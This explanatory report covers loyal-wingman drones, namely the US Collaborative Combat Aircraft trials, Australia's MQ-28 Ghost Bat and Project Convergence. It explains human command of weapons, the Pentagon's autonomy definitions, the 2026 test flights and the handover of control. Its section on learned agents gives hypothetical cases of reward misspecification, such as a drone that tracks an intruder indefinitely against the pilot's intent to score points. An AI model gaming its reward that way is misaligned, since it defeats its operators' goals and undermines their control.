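# Loyal wingman trials and human command: Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat and Project Convergence

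## What is a loyal wingman, and what does it mean for a crew to command one?

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one and acts on its crew's directions. The name comes from fighter formations, where the wingman is the pilot who flies beside the leader, covers the leader's blind spots and attacks what the leader assigns. The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and people now use that name for similar aircraft elsewhere. Crewed-uncrewed teaming (formerly "manned-unmanned teaming") is the broader practice of crewed and uncrewed vehicles working together under human direction.

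The US Air Force's CCA program, Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat program and the US Army's Project Convergence exercises all try out teams of this sort. In each, people direct the machines, which can mean steering an aircraft, giving it an area to patrol, approving each shot, or only watching with the power to call off an attack.

### Steering an aircraft and giving it a task

The familiar military drone is a remotely piloted aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper. Its pilot sits in a ground station with a stick and throttle, a second person works the cameras, and a satellite link carries their commands. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on the subject, classes such machines as remotely operated platforms, meaning those "actively controlled by an operator who is not physically on the platform".

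This arrangement keeps the crew out of danger but does not free them for other work. It also depends on the link, which adds delay and which an enemy can jam. A fighter pilot in combat could hardly fly a second aircraft by hand.

A pilot gives a loyal wingman a task, such as patrolling a stretch of sky 40 kilometers ahead and reporting anything that approaches from the east. Mission autonomy, the software that turns such an order into tactical actions, works out a patrol route, points the radar and adjusts the route when a contact appears. Separate software, called flight autonomy, keeps the aircraft flying safely and handles take-off, navigation and landing.

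The difference is one of degree, since a Reaper has an autopilot and a pilot can still order a wingman onto a particular heading. The way an aircraft flies also doesn't determine who decides to fire. An aircraft could fly a whole patrol without human input and still be unable to release a weapon until a person agrees.

### Why air forces want them

The case for loyal wingmen usually starts with money. The US Air Force has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because military aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate. Its officials have estimated that a CCA might cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter, so the price of 50 fighters would buy about 150 CCAs. The US program's term for this is "affordable mass", which Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes as central to the family of future combat aircraft that includes CCA.

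A fighter carries only a few missiles, so an air force needs many aircraft. Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* attributes the program's growth to worries about missile capacity, a shortage of pilots, and the losses that a long war against an opponent such as China would bring. An uncrewed aircraft can carry extra missiles, sensors or jamming equipment. A commander can also send it where it is likely to be shot down, because losing it would cost money but kill no crew.

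These reasons to buy the aircraft rest on forecasts, including an estimated price. The value of extra aircraft also depends on fan-out, the number of uncrewed vehicles one person can direct without performance falling. Three cheap aircraft could be worth less than one if directing all three overloads the pilot.

### The three efforts

IDGA's *How Armed Forces CCA Matured in 2025*, an overview from a company that runs defense conferences, dates the launch of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program to 2023. The program aims to produce an uncrewed jet that flies and fights alongside crewed fighters. In January 2024 the Air Force gave initial contracts to Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and that April it picked Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft close to the production design, according to the Congressional Research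 Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2024). At the time, the Air Force expected to order more than 100 within five years. By April 2026 it planned for more than 150 before fiscal year 2031, Army Recognition reported. In June 2026 the Air Force announced contracts to develop and produce the first generation, with six vendors competing to supply mission autonomy.

Australia started earlier. Boeing's Australian arm and the Royal Australian Air Force showed the aircraft now called the MQ-28A Ghost Bat to the public in February 2019. It first flew two years later and received its name in 2022. It is a jet about 12 meters long, smaller than a fighter, with a nose section that ground crews can swap to change its sensors. It is meant to work with crewed fighters and the E-7A Wedgetail, an airliner-sized radar plane, and extend what they can see and do.

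Project Convergence is a series of exercises with no aircraft of its own. The US Army held the first in 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, to find out how quickly sensors, command posts and weapons could pass targets to one another. Ground robots and small drones take part along with crewed vehicles. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023) pictures a robotic vehicle called Origin at the 2022 event, using a tethered drone to help soldiers scout an area. The series belongs beside the two aircraft programs because it deals with the same division of labor between people and machines, on the ground and across a much larger network.

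### The engagement chain

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, which makes it possible to say exactly where a person is involved. The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) joint doctrine on targeting lists find, fix, track, target and engage. *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a summary of the doctrine by the commercial handbook publisher The Lightning Press, calls these steps and the final one, assess, the "kill chain". It is also known as the engagement chain.

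The sequence is part of what soldiers call dynamic targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* applies that term to every target outside the day's prepared list. Staff normally start detailed planning for that list 72 hours before the day begins, which is impossible for an enemy aircraft that appears unexpectedly during a patrol.

Suppose that a fighter pilot has one armed uncrewed aircraft on patrol ahead, and that an unknown aircraft approaches.

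| Step | What happens | What software could do | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A contact appears at long range. | Scan the area and raise an alert. | Choose where to search; spot the contact on a display. |
| Fix | The team establishes where the contact is and what it is. | Combine radar and infrared readings and propose an aircraft type. | Judge whether the identification is good enough; order a closer look. |
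| Track | The team follows the contact's position, speed and heading. | Hold the track through turns and pass it between sensors. | Watch for a change in behavior, such as a turn for home. |
| Target | The contact becomes a target, and the team settles on a shooter and a weapon. | Rank contacts, calculate which aircraft has the better shot, or select the target outright. | Declare the contact hostile, check the rules of engagement, select it and permit the shot. |
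| Engage | A missile leaves the uncrewed aircraft and flies to the target. | Time the launch and guide the missile. | Trigger the launch, or call it off. |
| Assess | The team works out whether the missile hit. | Check whether the track has vanished or slowed. | Decide whether to fire again or leave. |

Software can contribute at every step, and much of this is old; radars in crewed fighters have maintained tracks automatically for decades. Finding, fixing and tracking are largely measurement. A machine can get them badly wrong, but the contact has a true position and type to measure against. Deciding whether to attack it is a judgment that carries legal responsibility. Release authorization, the human decision that permits a particular weapon to be fired, comes between "target" and "engage".

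The person who authorizes an engagement need not be the pilot. U.S. Air Force doctrine normally leaves that authority with the weapon's operator on planned missions, but the joint force commander decides who holds it for unplanned targets. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger part in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), an article that relies on Bloomberg's account of internal documents.

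### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role when a system fires a weapon. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without further human involvement once someone has switched it on.

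If jamming cuts the link just as the uncrewed aircraft reaches a firing position, an aircraft that needs the approval of a pilot in the loop will not fire, but one with a pilot on the loop may well fire unless its designers made a lost link count as a veto. Even with a working link, the pilot needs time to veto an attack. Two aircraft closing at a combined 600 meters per second cover 30 kilometers in 50 seconds, during which the pilot has to notice the attack, understand it and object.

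These phrases come from public and academic debate. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the policy as it stood before 2023, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in it. The 2023 glossary does without the phrase too. The U.S. Department of Defense has three definitions of its own:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
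- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that people intend to use only against single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's categories to popular phrases: autonomous to "out of the loop", operator-supervised to "on the loop", and semi-autonomous to "in the loop". The match is useful but inexact. The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, so a wingman that fires by itself while a pilot supervises still counts as autonomous. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a human selected the target, though the machine may choose when to fire, so the human decision can come well before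 the launch.

Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, instead of a single target, but a type of aircraft does not qualify. A pilot who marks four fighters on a display and orders an attack on them has selected targets. If the pilot instead orders the wingman to shoot down any fighter of that model in the area, software selects the targets, and the weapon is autonomous under the directive.

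The same hardware can fall into different classes, and none of the definitions depends on how clever the machine is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from July 2026, gives the example of the Altius, a small drone from Anduril. The company has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", since it can carry out a whole attack under supervision. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. Everyday usage is looser than the definitions. An Army Recognition caption for the picture of the Origin robot called it an autonomous weapons system, although the task in the picture was reconnaissance.

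These definitions may change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the president told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive in a memorandum of June 5, 2026. Just Security reported a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September. The wording quoted above is from January 2023.

### Why a self-guiding missile counts as semi-autonomous

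A modern air-to-air missile seems to attack by itself. The pilot selects a contact and fires, and the missile flies toward the point where its computer predicts the target will be. It switches on its own small radar only near the end, when the pilot may have long since turned away, then finds an aircraft and steers into it.

The U.S. Department of Defense nonetheless lists such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target and the missile only carries out that choice. When the missile's seeker switches on, it can detect anything within a limited volume of sky, called the "acquisition basket". The classification applies only if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the basket are the ones the operator selected. If another aircraft strays in, the missile may home on it. The classification therefore depends partly on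 how crews use the missile, because nothing in the missile itself guarantees that it will home on the selected target.

From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could search for enemy radars and destroy those it detected. It is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. Like an air-to-air missile, the Harpy homes in on its target without help, but a person need not have chosen the particular radar it hits.

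The distinction gets harder to apply as time passes between the order and the attack. In a hypothetical case from the same commentary, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes before. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that probably belonged to the formation. Enemy fighters could scatter much faster than tanks, and a loyal wingman can stay in the air far longer than a missile.

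The semi-autonomous class also allows more automation than its name suggests. Under the directive, software in such a weapon may acquire, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. In the patrol example, the uncrewed aircraft could handle most of each step and remain semi-autonomous, provided the pilot selected the target. When a developer calls a wingman semi-autonomous, the public learns who selects the target but little about how much the pilot knows when selecting it.

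### Four kinds of evidence

Armed forces and manufacturers use "test", "trial" and "experiment" loosely, and announcing that an aircraft will do something does not show that it can. The activities they have actually carried out fall into four kinds.

A demonstration shows that a function can work, usually under conditions that its sponsor picked, but it gives very little evidence of how often the function works. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p* to the power *n*. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a system that fails 95 percent of the time. Ten successes in ten attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of about 26 percent. Pushing that limit below 5 percent takes 59 successes without a miss, and hardly anyone fires that many missiles in a demonstration.

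In a developmental test, engineers measure the aircraft against its specification, one step at a time. They might check that a weapon separates cleanly from the aircraft, or measure how long a command takes to arrive. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that prepares its fighter units for war, used the term in February 2026 for CCA work on weapons integration. These tests give the most reliable measurements of the aircraft itself. But engineers script the events, and a specification seldom includes an enemy who adapts, so good results cannot show that a pilot and a wingman would win a fight.

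In an exercise, military units use the equipment roughly as they would in war. Air Combat Command used the term for an event with CCAs at Edwards Air Force Base in California that ended in spring 2026. Exercises reveal problems that engineers miss, such as a display that confuses people under pressure or a refueling routine that takes too long. Their results are hard to explain, though, because the crews, weather, tactics and opposing force all vary together. If the side with uncrewed aircraft does well, nobody can tell how much the aircraft contributed.

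Testing whether human command works well takes a controlled comparison, in which the same mission is run many times, one factor changes and the scoring rules are fixed in advance. If two fighters with four wingmen beat two fighters alone, the reason may be that they carried more missiles. The experimenters therefore have to keep the aircraft and weapons the same and vary who directs them, or how. Flying so many repetitions would be very expensive, so such studies mostly take place in simulators, and the results are only as good as the simulated sensors, weapons and enemy.

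Any of the four can involve a surrogate aircraft, a digital target or both. A surrogate aircraft is an existing drone that stands in for one still in development. Testers can use it to check whether the mission autonomy and the pilot's controls work, but not how the final aircraft will fly. A digital target is a simulated target fed to the aircraft's systems. It lets a crew rehearse the whole engagement chain safely and cheaply, but it leaves out the clutter, decoys and false returns that make real contacts hard to find and identify.

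## How does a crew direct an uncrewed aircraft in flight?

The pilot of a single-seat fighter has no crewmate to manage an uncrewed wingman, so giving it an order has to take very little time. In most US trials, the pilot has given orders on a touchscreen tablet in the cockpit. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports much debate about whether a tablet is the right device, but an order takes much the same path whatever the screen looks like.

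### One order from cockpit to drone

To send the wingman on patrol 40 kilometers ahead, for example, the pilot chooses "combat air patrol" on the tablet, marks the area on a map and presses send. A combat air patrol means circling in an area to intercept whatever enters it. The tablet's software, which engineers call the pilot vehicle interface, turns the pilot's choices into a short message with the type of task, the coordinates and the altitude.

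General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) describes how an F-22 pilot's orders reached an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet, during a flight on October 21, 2025. The orders went from the pilot's tablet to a computing module in the F-22 called GRACE (Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment), then to an L3Harris radio, which sent them to a matching radio in the MQ-20. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes GRACE as a way to add new software to the F-22 more easily.

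On the drone, mission autonomy software turns the order into a plan. For a patrol, it would probably draw a racetrack, two straight legs joined by half-circles. In a level turn, the radius of each half-circle is *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is the aircraft's speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *φ* is the angle of bank. At 250 meters per second and 45 degrees of bank, the radius is about 6.4 kilometers, so the racetrack is nearly 13 kilometers wide. If the pilot has marked an area only 10 kilometers wide, the software has to slow the aircraft or bank it more steeply. Banking at 60 degrees at the same speed narrows the track to about 7.4 kilometers, but the wings then have to carry twice the aircraft's weight.

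Mission autonomy passes the result to flight autonomy as a series of headings, heights and speeds. Flight autonomy moves the control surfaces and throttle to match them and corrects for wind many times a second, and the pilot sees neither the instructions nor the adjustments.

The drone sends status reports back over the same link. They would normally include its position and fuel, whether it has accepted the task, and any contacts its sensors have found. General Atomics says that when an F-35 pilot directed an MQ-20 in another demonstration, the drone also sent the fighter ADS-B tracks, which show the positions that most civil aircraft broadcast. If the reports show something unexpected, the pilot can send a new order, and mission autonomy replans from the drone's current position.

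A patrol order needs to arrive only once, whereas remote piloting requires a steady stream of commands. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone can keep circling, but the pilot no longer receives its reports and cannot change its task.

### The limits a crew sets beforehand

An order such as "patrol here" leaves many details unspecified, so the crew or its planners settle some of them before take-off. They can set an area the drone must stay inside, a band of altitudes, the kinds of contact it may approach, and a fuel level at which it must turn for home. They also need to decide what it should do if the link fails. It might hold its position for ten minutes and then fly back to base along a fixed route.

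To keep a drone inside its area, the software must start turning it before it reaches the boundary. A drone flying straight at the boundary needs at least one turn radius to avoid crossing it. At the speed and bank in the patrol example, that distance is 6.4 kilometers. The software also needs an accurate position, so a drone that has lost satellite navigation may cross the boundary while its instruments show it safely inside.

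Air-defense crews have long used three settings for weapons. Under "weapons hold" they fire only in self-defense or on a formal order, under "weapons tight" only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. A similar setting on a wingman could rule out a shot, but a person would still have to authorize any weapon release under Air Force policy. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons".

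The companies' releases on the American flights of February 2026 do not list the limits that crews set, which makes the flights harder to judge. Patrolling a large, empty block of airspace with no restrictions is easier for software than staying between two airliner routes.

### Two kinds of software and a common standard

Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs. At a symposium covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, he described mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat."

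Anduril built the YFQ-44A, one of the two CCA designs, to fly itself rather than be piloted remotely. Jason Levin, an engineering executive at the company, told Janes that the aircraft follows a mission plan, operates its own throttle and controls, and "returns to land at the push of a button". He described the person who monitors it as "on the loop", using a phrase that usually concerns weapons to talk about flying.

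"Semi-autonomous" also has more than one meaning. General Atomics and Anduril use it for an aircraft that flies itself under supervision, while in the Pentagon's directive it describes a weapon whose targets a person has selected. A CCA can therefore be semi-autonomous in the companies' sense even when it carries no weapon.

The Air Force has kept the two kinds of software separate with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for how mission autonomy connects to an aircraft. Any mission software that follows the standard should be able to run on any aircraft that also follows it. Combining the two kinds of software in one program might be simpler for a single aircraft from a single company.

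One reason for keeping the tactics software separate from the flight controls is safety. Engineers have to show that an aircraft will fly safely, and they would have to repeat much of that work whenever a change in tactics affected the flight controls. If the tactics are in a separate program, the Air Force can update them often without changing the flight controls that engineers have already tested.

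The other reason for the standard is commercial. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* says the standard is meant to prevent "vendor lock", in which only the company that made the aircraft can supply its software and so can charge what it likes. A standard also saves work. Two aircraft and six software suppliers would need 12 connections if each pairing had its own, but only eight if each product connects to the standard, and the saving grows with every new aircraft.

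Even with A-GRA, engineers still have to fit mission software to the aircraft. Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that engineers from Anduril and Shield AI, which makes the Hivemind mission software, spent several months fitting Hivemind to the YFQ-44A. They ran the combined system in simulation, first as software alone and then with the real hardware connected. A standard can set the format of a message that orders a turn, but the mission software still needs data on how tightly the aircraft can turn, or it will plan racetrack patterns that the aircraft cannot fly.

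### The flights of February 2026

The Air Force named its two suppliers of mission autonomy on February 12, 2026, after keeping most of that competition secret. Collins Aerospace, part of the defense company RTX, was to work with General Atomics, and Shield AI with Anduril. The Air Force said both suppliers were already in semi-autonomous flight testing. But a day later Shield AI announced that it expected to start flights on the YFQ-44A "in the coming months", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) reported. The first took place within two weeks.

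Collins' software, Sidekick, had flown by then on General Atomics' YFQ-42A, the other CCA design. Someone at a ground console switched on the autonomy mode, and an operator on the ground then sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours. No pilot in another aircraft took part. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports that the YFQ-42A carried out the commands "with high accuracy", but gives no figure and doesn't list the commands. Four hours is long enough to expose some faults that a short flight would miss, such as a program that slowly runs out of memory.

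On February 24, Anduril's YFQ-44A flew with two companies' mission software in one sortie. It took off and flew itself to a set point over the Mojave Desert, where Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, was activated and flew a series of test cards, the written instructions for each part of a test flight. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own software, Lattice, which flew the same test points before the aircraft landed. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) adds that the test included mid-flight changes to the mission.

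General Atomics had already switched between its own software and Hivemind on an airborne MQ-20 in 2025. The February flight did this on an actual CCA, and with Lattice, which the Air Force was not then considering for the first batch of aircraft. This is fairly good evidence that A-GRA works as intended, because the aircraft switched to software from outside the official pairing without landing.

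Flying the same test points twice on one aircraft in one day also comes close to a fair comparison of the two products. Neither company published scores, so outsiders cannot tell which flew better. Anduril said the remaining tests included weapons, flights with several aircraft and work with crewed fighters. By November, Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation and practiced long-range air combat tactics, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

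### An F-22 pilot directs an MQ-20

A flight on February 13, 2026 tested the pilot's side of the arrangement. An F-22 pilot flying from Edwards Air Force Base directed an MQ-20 with a tablet running Bashi, an interface made by the Boston company Autonodyne. General Atomics has used the MQ-20 as a surrogate aircraft for more than five years.

F-22 pilots had done this before. The October 2025 flight left from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Lockheed Martin (2025) stressed that the F-22 has a single seat, so the pilot giving the orders was also flying the jet. Autonodyne (2026) lists further flights in the last quarter of 2025 that paired the MQ-20 with an F-22 at Edwards and with an F-16 in Tucson, Arizona.

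In February the pilot ordered tactical maneuvers, changed the drone's waypoints (the map points that mark its route) and sent it on a combat air patrol. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) also lists "airborne threat engagement tasks", which Autonodyne's account leaves out. The drone carried out the orders and sent messages back. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, said the software also used the drone's own sensors "to make independent decisions", but he gave no example.

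*F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (The Aviationist, 2026) describes the engagement tasks as simulated, and neither company mentions a weapon release. General Atomics wrote of a "live engagement" between the two aircraft, where "live" most likely means that both were real and in the air.

The flight showed that a pilot can direct a drone by tablet while flying a fighter. The companies published nothing on how long it took to enter an order, how often the pilot had to repeat one, or how well the pilot flew while directing the drone. They reported no jamming and no opposing aircraft. The flight used one drone, which was not the model the Air Force intends to buy.

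The last of these gaps closed in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, though the flight again involved only one drone. Crewed fighters had flown beside both CCA designs during the summer without controlling them. The F-22 pilot sent what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives", and the drone's software carried them out as maneuvers and simulated combat tasks, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026).

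### Where the person sits

The person commanding a CCA doesn't have to be in a fighter, but the Air Force plans to pair its first CCAs with the F-22. The F-35 and the F-47, a fighter still in development, are due to follow, and the service is also considering versions of the F-15 and F-16.

| Place | Advantages | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter cockpit | Close to the drone; the pilot shares the same fight. | The pilot is also flying, and may be under attack. |
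| Radar aircraft | Several operators, large screens and a wide radar picture. | It stays farther back and is a valuable target. |
| Ground station | Room for a full crew, who can work in shifts. | Distant drones need a satellite or another relay. |
| Several sites in turn | Whoever is best placed takes command. | Each change of control can go wrong. |

The radio waves these links use travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. The usual estimate of the range in kilometers is 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the antenna heights in meters. Two aircraft at 10,000 meters could in principle communicate across about 820 kilometers. A ground antenna on a 10-meter mast could reach a drone at 10,000 meters from only about 425 kilometers away, and less if there are hills in the way.

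Beyond that range, a ground crew can use a satellite. A satellite in geostationary orbit, almost 36,000 kilometers up, delays signals by roughly a quarter of a second in each direction. This makes steering by hand awkward but is hardly noticeable when ordering a patrol. Satellites in low orbit cut the delay to hundredths of a second. An MQ-20 used a low-orbit satellite link on February 24, the day of the software switch, in a separate exercise described in General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026).

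A radar aircraft is something of a compromise because it flies high enough for a long direct link and its operators don't have to fly it, as Australian crews found when they directed Ghost Bats from an E-7A. American trials have used fighter cockpits more, including trials in which pilots directed XQ-58A drones from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Much of the case for a cockpit is that a pilot 40 kilometers from the drone may still reach it when jamming has cut off everyone farther away. But the pilot is also likely to be the busiest of the possible commanders. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data".

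### Handing over control

A wingman may need more than one commander in a single flight. A ground crew could launch it, a fighter pilot could direct it in combat, and a radar aircraft could take over if that pilot ran low on fuel. Trevithick reports that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of one another's drones.

Crews of remotely piloted aircraft have handed control to one another for years. A Reaper crew near the runway typically controls the takeoff over a direct radio link, then passes the aircraft to a second crew, who control it by satellite and may be on another continent. The two crews talk and compare settings before the handover. If the second crew's throttle lever is in a different position from the first crew's, the engine will respond to the difference the moment control changes.

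A wingman has no remote throttle to match, but the new commander has to take over its task and its limits. A safe handover would go roughly like this:

1. The new commander opens a link to the drone and asks for control.
2. The current commander agrees, and the drone sends the newcomer its position, fuel, weapons, present task and limits.
3. The newcomer checks these and accepts.
4. The drone records the change, confirms it to both and from then on ignores orders from the old commander.

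The order of the steps guards against two failures that a lost message could cause: a drone with two commanders who give it conflicting orders, and a drone with no commander. Suppose the previous commander sends "you have control" and hears nothing back. They can't tell whether the message or the reply was lost. More confirmations don't solve this, because the last one can always get lost too. A sound design therefore stores the record of who has control on the drone itself. If a handover breaks off halfway, the previous commander keeps control. If the drone's link to that commander has also failed, it follows its lost-link plan.

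An operator can also hand over partial control of an aircraft. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for controlling drones, defines five levels of control, from receiving a drone's data through another station to full control, including launch and landing. A fighter pilot who takes over a wingman in the air and gives it back before landing would have level four control. Crews also have to agree on who can authorize weapons release after a handover, since the new commander may have seen the target for only a few seconds.

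The companies' accounts of the February flight with the F-22 do not explain how the pilot gained control of the MQ-20 or gave it up. When the YFQ-44A switched software, control passed from one program to another while the same people stayed in charge. That was probably easier than a handover between people, because flight autonomy could keep the aircraft level in between.

### Scripted and learned agents

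An "agent" is the part of mission autonomy that picks the next action, and engineers can build one in two main ways. One is to script it as a set of rules. For example, one rule might make the drone turn toward an unknown contact that comes within 60 kilometers and point its radar at it, and another might make the drone break off the approach when fuel falls below 30 percent. Real scripts contain hundreds of such rules, often arranged in a tree that the program checks from the top several times a second. When the drone does something odd, an engineer can look up which rule triggered it.

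A learned agent gets its behavior from practice. In reinforcement learning, engineers build a simulator and a scoring rule, and let the agent fly an enormous number of simulated missions. The agent is usually a neural network, a large formula whose output depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of missions, the training program adjusts those numbers so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. It seeks the numbers that make this quantity as large as possible on average:

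*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the score at the first moment, *r*₁ the score at the next, and so on. The discount factor *γ* (gamma) is slightly below 1, so later scores count for less.

Training is appealing because it can find tactics nobody thought to write down. An air fight has too many situations for a rule to cover each one well, and an enemy that has watched a script a few times may find it easy to exploit.

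Engineers choose only the score and the simulator, so the agent's behavior can surprise them. Suppose the discount factor *γ* is 0.99 and the agent acts ten times a second. A score one minute away is 600 steps off, so it is multiplied by 0.99 to the power 600, or about 0.002, and the agent gives it almost no weight. The agent might chase a contact well and then run out of fuel on the way home. Or suppose engineers award points for every second the drone holds a radar track. The agent may then learn to follow an intruder indefinitely when the pilot wanted it to drive the intruder off. Engineers can correct both faults, but only if they run a test that reveals them.

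Finding the right tests is harder for a learned agent than for a scripted one. If ten quantities describe a situation and each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations, and a simulator running a million a day would need 27 years to try them all. With a scripted agent, testers can concentrate on the points where its rules change. If a rule changes at 60 kilometers, for example, they can test contacts at 59 and 61. A neural network has no written thresholds, so a small change in its inputs might alter its action where nobody thought to check. Real radar returns also differ from simulated ones, and training gives no assurance about conditions the simulator left out. If the agent is trained further to fix a fault, testers have to search again, because the training changes numbers that affect everything else the agent does.

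Scripts can also behave unexpectedly. Thirty rules that can each be on or off have more than a billion combinations, and the engineers who wrote them won't have thought through most of those. The difference is that an engineer can usually explain a script's mistake afterward and fix the rule that caused it.

Designers can combine the two methods, for example by letting a learned agent choose maneuvers while a scripted layer blocks any that would leave the assigned area or break the altitude limits. The separation in A-GRA suits this arrangement, since flight autonomy can reject a dangerous command from either kind of agent. The scripted layer protects against crashes and leaving the assigned area, but it does much less to help a pilot predict which way the wingman will turn in the next five seconds.

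The February announcements don't specify whether the agent that flew was scripted or trained. Shield AI contrasts Hivemind with autopilots that "simply follow preplanned routes" and says it can reroute around obstacles and respond to unexpected conditions, but either a good script or a trained network could do that.

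## What have the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft trials shown?

The US Air Force is flight-testing two CCA designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. In these names, F stands for fighter, Q for uncrewed and Y for prototype, and production versions drop the Y. Between August 2025 and early December 2026, both designs made their first flights, carried and then fired missiles, and flew beside crewed fighters. The Air Force and the manufacturers described these events in press releases and interviews that gave very few measurements.

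### First flights and inert missiles

The YFQ-42A first flew on August 27, 2025, at a test site in California. The flight supplied data on airworthiness, flight autonomy and mission systems, according to ASDNews' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Takes to Air for Flight Testing* (2025), a copy of the Air Force's announcement. The YFQ-44A followed in October and flew itself under supervision from the start. A first flight is the most basic kind of developmental test, in which engineers compare the aircraft with their computer models, for example in how sharply it responds when a control surface moves. This may reveal a bad design, but there is no mission for a crew to direct.

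The Air Force then moved on to weapons. In February 2026 it began captive carry tests, in which an aircraft takes off and lands with a missile still attached. The missiles had no explosives. The tests checked that the structure could bear the load, the aircraft still flew properly, and the aircraft and weapon were compatible, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*. The YFQ-44A carried the AIM-120 AMRAAM, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, which weighs about 160 kilograms. Under a wing, the missile adds drag, loads the structure and shifts the aircraft's balance. Engineers and test pilots did the work, which the Air Force stressed was about safe integration, "not operational employment".

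Further tests covered the data link between aircraft and missile. The U.S. Air Force said the aircraft carried out operators' commands "precisely" in a simulated environment. Of all the weapons work before the first launch, this came closest to testing human command. The Air Force's release did not support the word "precisely" with the number of commands sent, the number carried out correctly or the delay for each.

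### The crash of April 6

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff near a General Atomics-owned airport in the California desert. The crash injured no one but destroyed the aircraft, and no YFQ-42A flew again for about six weeks. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", which engineers corrected in software.

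An autopilot needs both quantities to get an aircraft off the ground safely. The slowest speed at which a wing can hold an aircraft up is

*v* = √(2*W* / *ρSC*)

where *W* is the weight, *ρ* the density of the air, *S* the wing area and *C* the highest lift coefficient the wing can reach. The speed rises with the square root of the weight, so an aircraft 10 percent heavier than the figure in its software needs about 5 percent more speed to fly.

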